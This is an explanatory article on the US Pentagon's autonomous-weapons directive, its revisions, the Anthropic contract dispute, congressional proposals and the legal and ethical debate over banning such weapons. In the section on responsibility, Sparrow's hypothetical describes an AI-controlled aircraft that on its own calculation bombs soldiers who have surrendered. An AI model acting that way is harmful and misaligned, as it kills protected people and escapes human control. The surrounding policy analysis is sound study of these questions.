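Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official, and the three officials now need results as well as plans. Tests must have shown that the controls, the training and the boat let people exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the boat quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring the boat's surroundings and data for changes that could cause failures, and lawyers must have completed their full review.

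Fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, even if it is still a prototype. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count. The GARC drone boat that attacked the former USS Peleliu in July 2026 was taking part in an exercise, so it would not have needed the second approval for that attack even if it had chosen its own target. The Corsairs that hit Bandar Abbas five days earlier were in operational use, so they would have needed the approval if they were autonomous weapons. Outsiders cannot check whether they had it. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

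An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials considered. The directive does not define "substantially", but moving the boat from a quiet harbour to a crowded strait would probably require new reviews. A routine update to its recognition software might not, although it could change which vessels the boat attacks.

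### What the tests must show

The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by jamming its radio or setting out decoys. Testers must look for behaviour that the designers did not foresee, which is a particular concern with swarms, and test the weapon against cyberattacks. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data.

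When engineers change the software after the weapon's first operational trials, testers must make sure the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. A new mode of operation may also need its own trials.

The directive sets no numerical limit on the risk of unintended attacks. It requires officials to reduce that risk to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". A good test of the harbour boat would include many harmless launches with broken transponders. If the boat attacked one in a thousand of them, the three officials would have to decide for themselves whether that was acceptable.

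### Exemptions and waivers

The largest exemption from senior review is for semi-autonomous weapons. For example, a drone that guides itself for the last few seconds towards a truck its pilot has chosen does not need an under secretary's approval.

The supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships are also exempt. Those that protect deployed unmanned craft are exempt if they attack only equipment. So are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a device that jams enemy radar. All of these must still meet the rules on human judgment, testing and legal review. The Pentagon's purchasing rules must also require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, which officials should complete before development and again before fielding.

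A semi-autonomous weapon loses its exemption from review if it has any mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. A drone whose software could select targets, but whose every official mode leaves that to an operator, could arguably skip the review. Commanders would still need approval before using that ability, because the directive forbids them to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that requires approval without getting it first. This rule binds American officers but does not physically prevent the drone from selecting targets.

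In cases of "urgent military need", any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive both reviews. The waiver clause has no time limit. A waiver would not cancel the separate duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgment. But the senior officials would no longer have to verify that anyone had carried out those duties, which is the purpose of the reviews.

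### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), differs from the current one on several points that affect operators. Copies still circulate, including one from a Pentagon website, so readers can easily mistake the old wording for current policy.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft loses its radio link | It must not select and attack new targets by itself | No separate rule |
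| Targets that exempt supervised weapons may select | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| What exempt supervised weapons may defend | Crewed bases and platforms | Crewed bases and platforms, and deployed unmanned craft |
| Weapon cannot finish an attack as intended | Stop, or "seek" an operator's input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" an operator's input before continuing |
| Waiver of the senior reviews | Does not cover the legal review | No such exception in the clause, but a legal review remains compulsory elsewhere in the text |

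The missing rule on lost communications matters less than it might seem. The 2012 text explicitly prohibited a drone that had lost contact from swapping its operator's target for another. The 2023 text omits this ban, but under the directive's definitions a drone built to make that swap by itself would be an autonomous weapon, so its makers could not call it semi-autonomous and would need senior approval. Even in 2012, senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the rule. Engineers no longer have a plain instruction and must work out the same answer from the glossary.

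The rule on targeting people has changed even less. Both versions require the senior review for a supervised gun that selects people as targets, but neither bans such a gun. The senior officials could approve a sentry gun that fires by itself at intruders on foot.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite at the Pentagon, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Lawfare likewise judged that it was meant to clarify the policy rather than change it substantially. The document grew from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, mostly because the new version added ethical principles for AI, a flowchart of the review process and a working group that advises on which weapons need review.

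That description is mostly fair, but the exemption for weapons that protect unmanned craft is a real change. In 2012, a supervised gun that chose its own targets to defend a crewless patrol boat would have needed senior approval. Since 2023, such a gun has been exempt as long as it attacks only equipment. The change suited the Navy, which was about to buy hundreds of such boats.

### Is a human always in the loop?

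Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to be in the loop when autonomous capabilities are used. It has a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets without an operator, and some of those weapons need no senior approval. Horowitz said in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Yet in June 2026, a Pentagon official told a reporter that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

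The official's statement does not match practice either. In Phalanx's automatic mode, nobody selects the individual missiles it fires at, and the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 did not realise they had let the system fire.

The official may have been using "in the loop" loosely, to mean that a person always decides to switch a weapon on and is responsible for what it does. NOTUS also quotes the official as saying that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The claim is defensible in that sense, but it would be equally true of a drone that searches for its own targets for hours after someone launches it.

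In a second statement, which went further, an official said that the Pentagon's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. This may be true of its AI today, since Phalanx relies on older methods. But the same report revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a move from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

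These passages come from a chapter on the future and do not order anyone to build a weapon. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. Still, a military that expected to keep a person in the loop for every attack would have no reason to write such a chapter.

The directive also barely covers software that only advises people. Its testing rules, described above, do apply to AI in weapons, although NOTUS writes that it does not cover AI testing. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program that suggests targets to officers at a headquarters is not obviously one. In the war with Iran, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped to organise a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours. The United States also mistakenly struck a girls' school that had been labelled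 as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. Human approval will not prevent such a mistake if the officers approving the strike are given the same wrong label as the software.

### How much judgment is appropriate?

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, objects that "appropriate levels" is too vague. The Pentagon can decide what is appropriate for each weapon, and a commander's general order from hours earlier might count. The group also thinks "judgment" is weaker than "control", because an operator may judge that an attack is a mistake but have no means of stopping it.

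American officials defend the vagueness as flexibility. In a paper for the UN talks, quoted in a Congressional Research Service briefing, they argued that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons and situations, and even between functions of the same weapon. On this reading, people exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and do not have to control it by hand.

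Phalanx is a good example for the officials, because a sailor who had to approve every shot would often be too late, and there are few harmless objects that the gun could mistake for missiles. A drone searching a town for military vehicles would encounter many civilian ones, and its commander might have launched it an hour earlier. The directive requires an "appropriate" level of judgment for both weapons, but gives the officials who review the drone no test for when that level is too low. Strict officials can apply a flexible standard strictly, but outsiders rarely learn what the officials decided.

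### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can set stricter terms than the directive. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, for example, prohibited the use of its AI models in fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to change its contract, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including labelling the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

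Anthropic argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but it did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a lawful product.

The two sides therefore disagreed less about the weapons of 2026 than about who should decide on later ones. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and the directive allows them after review, so "any lawful use" could include them. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive, but it needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract.

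Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising it. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling settled how much human control a weapon needs.

### An order to rewrite the directive

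President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The passages that critics and the press have quoted do not specify what the new text should contain, but the memorandum is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

A week later Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allied forces and civilians. He also worried that an enemy who wanted American forces out of an allied country might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people there, and that the host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States.

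Gallego sent Hegseth a letter with six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. One was whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. Another was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that took over the Replicator drone programme, has staff who work on preventing civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him about a week later.

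Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned about the rewrite, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and because the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. Rounds's point supports frequent reviews, but it does not show that the safeguards in the current text have caused delays.

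News searches on 4 December 2026 found no revised directive, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text therefore appears to remain in force, and it is unclear what the revision would change. A revised directive could already exist, because the Pentagon does not always announce such changes. The targeting doctrine had been in force for about two months before Bloomberg reported on it. But the 2012 and 2023 directives were both public, so a secret replacement would break with past practice.

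### What Congress might put into law

The directive is an internal policy that the Pentagon can change without Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to make parts of it law, which the Pentagon could not change by itself. The committee's draft of the 2027 defence act, finished on 10 June 2026, repeats the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would make the senior review process a legal requirement.

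The draft also goes beyond the directive. As Liang describes it, weapons would have to allow a person to supervise them and include a means of stopping an attack. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and records of how they selected their targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

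Rules like these could make "on the loop" the minimum for an American weapon's design, whereas the current directive allows officials to approve unsupervised weapons too. They would be hard to apply to a drone built to fight under heavy jamming, since nobody can supervise it or take manual control once the link is lost. Such a drone might meet the requirement as built but fail it for most of its flight. Whether it complied would depend largely on whether the Pentagon read the law as a rule about what the weapon can do or about what happens in each attack.

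Supervision does not guarantee careful checking either, since an operator with a stop button and six seconds per target could satisfy every item on the list. NOTUS points out that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve, and Liang's summary includes no minimum decision time, such as the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed in April.

The Senate committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Its Republican majority accepted provisions drafted by two leading Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The House committee's version would instruct the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its policy, but would let the Pentagon decide more of the details.

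Horowitz was calm about the rewrite but still saw a role for Congress, saying a law could establish that people are central to decisions about force. Such a law would still need people to enforce it. The Senate bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

None of this was law by mid-November, when House and Senate negotiators were still working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. The midterm elections had made the outcome harder to predict, because Democrats had won both chambers and would take over in January. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a short, crowded session in which Republicans hoped to pass their priorities before then. The two sides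 disagreed mainly over total spending and Iran, not autonomous weapons.

### Ten projects under examination

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined whether the people who build weapons follow these rules in a report of 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets on the battlefield, and others process surveillance or help commanders with tactical decisions.

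The GAO compared the projects with six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, including testing and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

| | Officials out of ten |
|---|---:|
| Had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| Said the project's requirements did not align with the responsible AI principles | 4 |
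| Did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

The first number is not necessarily bad news, since teams can address the risks they find, and finding none may mean that a team did not look. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring. The directive requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can be fielded. It is unclear from the published account whether any of the three projects was such a weapon.

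The review covered ten of more than 300 projects, too few to establish how common these problems are. Most of the ten teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, noted that the 2021 memo is not a formal instruction. For weapons, however, the directive requires AI to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy, so weapons developers have less freedom than developers of office software.

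Officials told the GAO that they would follow the principles better if they had more expert help. In 2023 the division that provides this help received permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. Three people can hardly advise 300 projects in any depth. KJZZ reports that the GAO recommended fixing the shortage and clarifying the duties of the office that oversees AI. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request, meanwhile, included $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance programme.

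### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered work on drones under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. The project's leaders are Owen West, a Marine veteran who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems.

The command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the earlier deadlines in a memo that West and Strasiser issued on 30 November. They were to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, including orders for the services to set up careers in robotics. They were to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon was to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

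Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning it could buy equipment and manage a budget much as the Army or Navy does. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. More exactly, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but its four-star commander needs Senate confirmation, and the powers over money and purchasing may need new legislation. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the November memo.

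The Senate's defence bill would permit a similar command, with its own budget and career paths but more limited purchasing powers. The command would also have authority over operational testing, which could speed up useful trials with soldiers and sailors. But it would then be judging weapons that it was under pressure to field quickly.

Published accounts of the project's memos and of an October letter from its leaders cover money, deadlines, testing and purchasing, but mention no rule on who must select a target or approve an attack. The command's approved mission mentions "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "persistent combat power", but not human judgment. The directive still applies to the command, because it covers every part of the Pentagon, including combatant commands. However, the new headquarters has not yet explained how it will move quickly while completing two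 rounds of senior review.

The October letter shows where the two could conflict. West and Strasiser wrote that the Pentagon would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions and exercises fit easily with the directive, since they can produce the test results that the senior officials need. Combat fits less easily, because a prototype used in combat counts as fielded under the directive. An autonomous weapon must therefore pass both reviews before its first fight, unless it is exempt or has a waiver.

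## Should fully automated lethal weapons be banned?

American policy allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but critics want international law to ban at least some of them. They argue that armies cannot lawfully use such weapons among civilians, that nobody would be held responsible for an attack no one foresaw, that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and that the weapons would make wars easier to start and harder to control. The strength of each argument depends mostly on what the weapon attacks and where, and less on how advanced its software is.

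The main campaigners want only some autonomous weapons banned. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, calls for a treaty "prohibiting certain autonomous weapons systems and regulating others". Much of the dispute is therefore about which weapons to ban.

### Can an army use these weapons lawfully?

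Three rules in the law of war matter most here. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

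*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, makes the fullest legal case for new limits. It starts from the premise that people who switch on an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. Because the law places its duties on people, not machines, commanders must judge in advance every attack the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. A commander can probably do that for ten minutes over an empty stretch of water, but it is close to impossible for an afternoon over a town.

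Suppose a navy sends a weapon to hunt enemy warships in the open sea. A warship is a military objective "by nature", so it is normally a lawful target whatever it is doing. It also has a distinctive shape, sound and radar reflection. A weapon triggered by the signature of a particular type of submarine, which is the ICRC's example, is unlikely to attack a merchant ship by mistake. A warship can surrender and a hospital ship is protected, but there are few such exceptions and few civilians nearby.

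The conditions are the opposite for a weapon that hunts people in a town. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they are doing and why, and can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain, and a camera would record the same movements in both cases. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can also look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it and fire. Countries even disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk.

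The number of harmless objects in an area matters as much as the difficulty of recognising them, as it did with Patriot's false alarms in Iraq. Suppose the software mistakes one harmless object in a hundred for a target. With five merchant ships in the area, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5 per cent. In a town with 5,000 civilians and 50 fighters, the software would mark about 50 civilians as targets, so even if it found every fighter, about half the people on its list would be civilians. Its error rate would probably be higher in the town, since people are harder to classify than ships.

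A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, and families may be fleeing in trucks of the same model. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships.

Proportionality is harder to automate than distinction. Software can estimate how many people an explosion would hurt, but the military advantage of an attack depends on the rest of the battle. Destroying a tank that blocks a bridge may be very useful at noon, when a brigade needs to cross, but almost useless at six, when the enemy has already left. Defenders of these weapons reply that the weapon doesn't have to make this judgment, because a commander can decide beforehand how much risk to bystanders is acceptable to destroy a tank, and launch only where the risk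 is lower. This argument is strong for a short attack in an empty area, but it gets weaker the longer the weapon stays in the air.

A commander can sometimes judge several strikes together. If drones attack a group of radars to open a gap in the enemy's air defences, the ICRC accepts that the commander may consider what each strike contributes to the whole attack. But if a swarm attacks unrelated vehicles wherever it finds them, each strike must be justified by its own military advantage.

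The best-known legal reply to *Losing Humanity*, an early Human Rights Watch report, is *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* by Schmitt, a law professor. Schmitt said the report blurred the difference between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and the unlawful use of a lawful weapon. A weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus is unlawful to use in a city but might be lawful in a desert without buses. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) likewise says that critics misunderstand the rule and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

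Schmitt's distinction refutes the claim that all autonomous weapons are already illegal, but it does not show that armies will use them only in places without civilians, such as deserts. The ICRC says that most current autonomous weapons attack military equipment in such places, often under supervision, but it sees armies loosening those limits.

The ICRC thinks a complex swarm that relies on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and therefore already unlawful, because its commander could predict its behaviour only as a set of probabilities. This argument is somewhat too broad, since gunners also work with probabilities. However, gunners have measured how widely their shells scatter around the aiming point, whereas a swarm could make mistakes anywhere in its search area. Extensive testing might reduce this difference for a simple swarm.

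The other problem is that many drones attacking soldiers at once may leave no survivors if they cannot recognise those who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC warns that this could break the old rule against giving "no quarter", which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

### Who answers for an attack nobody foresaw?

The philosopher Sparrow (2007) made the most influential argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots*. He assumes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". He then imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

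Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be put on trial. The programmers may have warned the buyer about the risk, and they cannot control what a learning machine does later, so they are no more responsible for it than parents are for their grown-up children. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control but is not mature enough to take the blame. This lack of anyone who can fairly be held responsible has become known as the responsibility gap.

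Commanders already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, because they accepted that risk when they gave the order. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons, which he considers similar to other long-range weapons. But he thinks the comparison fails for a machine that really makes its own choices, because the more freely it chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

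Because of this concession, Sparrow's paper gives no strong reason to ban the drones of 2026, though it might give one to ban their successors. A drone that compares camera images with a list of vehicles does not have reasons of its own in his sense, and an officer who releases it over a busy road is an obvious person to blame.

Other writers think existing institutions can close even the wider gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can share responsibility among the people involved. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, published by the American think tank IEET, draws on work by the lawyer Neha Jain and points to legal doctrines for people who direct the actions of others. A senior officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does. Navies already do something similar when they dismiss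 a captain who was asleep when the ship ran aground.

However, dismissing a captain is much easier than convicting one of a war crime. A conviction generally requires proof that the accused intended the crime or knowingly took an unacceptable risk. If an officer releases a well-tested drone over an area that seems empty, and it kills a family, the officer may not have committed a crime. The same would be true if a stray shell had killed them. The state can still owe compensation even if no one is convicted.

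Responsibility for a mistake is also difficult to trace when several people are involved. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, gives the example of a commander who orders a drone to attack a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat at a certain map position. If the drone kills a civilian instead, the description may have been too broad, engineers may have tested the software badly, or the supervisor may have missed a warning. DiNapoli thinks that somebody will be responsible as long as people kept control at each stage. To find out who, investigators would need a record of what the drone detected and why it attacked. The drone may also have been hacked, a risk that *Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives as a reason for caution, even though its subtitle calls the responsibility gap "alleged".

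Requiring such records and making one named officer accountable for each launch would solve much of the practical problem. It would not satisfy someone who thinks the officer is taking the blame for a decision that no person made.

### Is it wrong even if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

The argument from dignity applies even to weapons that make no errors. The ICRC argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, an online introduction to its position, that letting machines make life-and-death decisions diminishes both the moral agency of the users and the dignity of the people they attack. The underlying idea is that nobody should be killed unless a person has considered whether to take that life, whereas a machine only compares sensor readings with a description of a target. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*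 (2023) reports a joint appeal in which the heads of the UN and the ICRC called the targeting of humans by machines a moral line that nobody should cross.

Critics answer that soldiers have long killed people they never considered individually. A gun crew that shells a trench at night does not know who is in it, and a shell does not obviously show its victim more respect than a drone does. Robillard (2017), in *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong*, concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. If he is right, the people who build and launch them still make the moral decision.

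Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gun crew at least decided to attack that trench at that moment, or they can accept the comparison and condemn other weapons too. Sparrow does the latter with anti-personnel mines, which he thinks are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies.

The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly but allow some that target tanks, although the people inside may also die. The legal argument explains this distinction better than the dignity argument does, because a tank is easier to identify than a fighter on foot. If the dignity objection is that a machine decided to kill someone, it should apply equally to a tank's crew, and so it supports a wider ban than the ICRC proposes.

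Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case on the other side in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, arguing that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to shoot first to save itself, so it can hold fire while a target is uncertain. It does not act out of anger, as a soldier might after a friend's death. It might also avoid the human habit of seeing what one expects, which Arkin thought had contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an airliner. He cited an American military survey from Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

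Brown also suggests in *Out of the Loop* (2016) that machines may suit the task better than humans. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller compare both humans and machines with what the law of war requires. This is fairer than expecting machines to be perfect, because a weapon that sometimes kills civilians may still kill fewer than the soldiers it replaces.

But many autonomous drones should be compared with a remote operator, not with a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. The operator is not in danger either, so can also wait. The operator can have the same cameras as the autonomous drone, and software that warns of a possible mistake. Arkin would have to show that the machine does better than this operator, not only better than infantry under fire. Human feelings can also prevent killings, as when a soldier spares a boy with a rifle.

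Experiments could settle part of this debate by comparing autonomous software, operators working alone and operators with software advice. Testers could show each the same realistic scenes and count the wrongful attacks and the real targets missed. The scenes would need to include wounded soldiers, people surrendering, farmers with tools and enemies in disguise, and the software must not have been trained on any of them. Testers would need many scenes because serious mistakes may be rare. To be 95 per cent confident that the software errs in fewer than one in a thousand scenes, they would have to see it handle about 3,000 without an error.

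Even that would not be enough, because enemies adapt to a weapon once they have encountered it. Independent investigators would also have to compare real attacks. No army appears to have published such a comparison, so Arkin's claim remains unproven. Arkin has supported a moratorium until such machines can meet the required standard. Good results would still not persuade people who object to machines deciding at all, because their objection does not depend on the error rate.

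### Would these weapons make the world more dangerous?

The joint appeal of 2023 warned that leaders may go to war more readily if it seems less risky to their own forces, and that violence may then escalate unintentionally. The speed of automated weapons could make such escalation worse. For example, two navies might be patrolling a strait with armed drone boats when one boat swerves to avoid a fishing net. If the other side's software classifies the turn as an attack and opens fire, the first navy's boats could shoot back, and a dozen boats might be sunk before either admiral can intervene.

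An incident between unmanned craft can also be easier to forgive. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that keeping people off a vehicle can calm a crisis. It doesn't support letting software decide when the vehicle fires, because Trump had time to change his mind and no one would have that time with the boats in the strait.

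A remotely controlled boat protects troops as well as an autonomous one does, by keeping its operator out of danger. Autonomy in choosing targets mainly adds speed and resistance to jamming, which matter much less when an operator has a working link and a minute to decide.

Deterrence is perhaps the best strategic argument for autonomous swarms. A country that fears an invasion by sea could threaten to sink the landing ships with thousands of cheap drones, but the threat would not be credible if a jammer could stop them all. Landing ships are also relatively suitable targets because they are military. But an invasion would likely happen near ports and shipping lanes, where the drones would also encounter merchant ships.

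The same low cost would help other users. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. Although a treaty would not stop a gang from combining a commercial drone with recognition software, it could stop factories from making thousands of finished weapons, some of which armies would eventually lose or sell.

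Many people who dislike autonomous weapons still oppose a ban because they expect rivals to cheat. Brown thinks countries will develop the weapons whatever the critics say. Sparrow opposes the weapons but sees the same pressure to develop them, because weapons that wait for human approval would be at a disadvantage against those that do not. DiNapoli answers that this reasoning would count against every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons.

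His answer is fair, but chemical weapons are easier to police. Inspectors can find a stockpile of nerve gas, whereas a software update might turn a supervised drone into an unsupervised one overnight. A treaty would probably need to rely more on evidence from attacks than on inspections. Gathering that evidence is difficult but not hopeless, as Ukraine's investigation of the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia showed.

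#### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American security analyst, argued in 2020 that large armed swarms without human control should count as weapons of mass destruction because they could cause mass casualties and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that an army with rifles needs many people to kill many people, but one person might launch any number of autonomous drones.

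The Pentagon planned to pay roughly $5,000 each for simple attack drones. At that price, 10,000 of them would cost $50 million. If defenders stopped nine in ten and each of the others killed one person, a thousand people would die. The attacker would need few soldiers to carry out such a massacre.

Critics object more to calling swarms weapons of mass destruction than to the calculations behind the label. A UN commission defined such weapons in 1948 as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus future weapons with comparable destructive effects. A swarm's effect grows only with the number of drones, and somebody has to buy, transport and launch each one. Scharre argued in 2017 that defences against small drones already existed and that terrorists would struggle to obtain thousands of military ones. The label would also be a poor fit for a swarm that attacks only missiles.

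The swarms known from combat in Ukraine usually have about three drones, so the comparison concerns a possible future. The danger would come mainly from the number of drones, since ten thousand uncoordinated drones could kill about as many people in a crowded city as a coordinated swarm of the same size. A rule meant to prevent mass killing should therefore limit how many autonomous weapons one commander may release against people, whether or not they form a swarm.

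### What would meaningful human control demand?

Many states and campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" over weapons. DiNapoli traces the phrase's role in international talks to a 2014 paper by the British group Article 36. States have never agreed on what it means, and he compares four proposals:

| Proposed by | What people would need |
|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, time to think about the target, and a quick way to stop the attack |
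| Center for a New American Security, 2015 | Informed decisions, enough information to judge legality, a tested weapon and proper training |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable technology, accurate information, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability |
| ICRC, 2017 | Predictability, supervision with the ability to intervene, limits on targets, place and time, and enough knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings |

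These proposals differ on which weapons already in use would be acceptable. The ship-defence gun Phalanx would probably meet the Center for a New American Security's standard, because trained sailors decide when to switch on a well-tested weapon. It would probably fail the robot arms control committee's test, because nobody has time to think about each incoming missile. A search drone without a radio link would be unacceptable under the three proposals that require a chance to intervene.

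Critics complain that "meaningful human control" is so vague that states could endorse the phrase and go on doing what they like. The United States has repeatedly rejected it. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt it and considers the vagueness useful. The law of war already contains loose standards, such as the duty to take "all feasible precautions", and states work out their meaning in practice. He calls control meaningful if a person can "understand and shape" what the system does.

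His version lets people exercise control while designing and testing a weapon, operating it or supervising it, and more control at one stage could make up for less at another. The supervisor of a swarm would not need to approve each drone's action if she received immediate feedback and could correct the group. But the feedback may arrive only after the first wrong strike. And if good testing can make up for having no supervisor, almost any well-tested weapon might count as being under human control, which is what campaigners hope to prevent.

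The phrase would be more useful if a treaty tied it to requirements that outsiders could check, such as a maximum search time, a permitted list of targets and a working stop command. Negotiators would then argue about what the specific limits should be.

### Three remedies and two swarms

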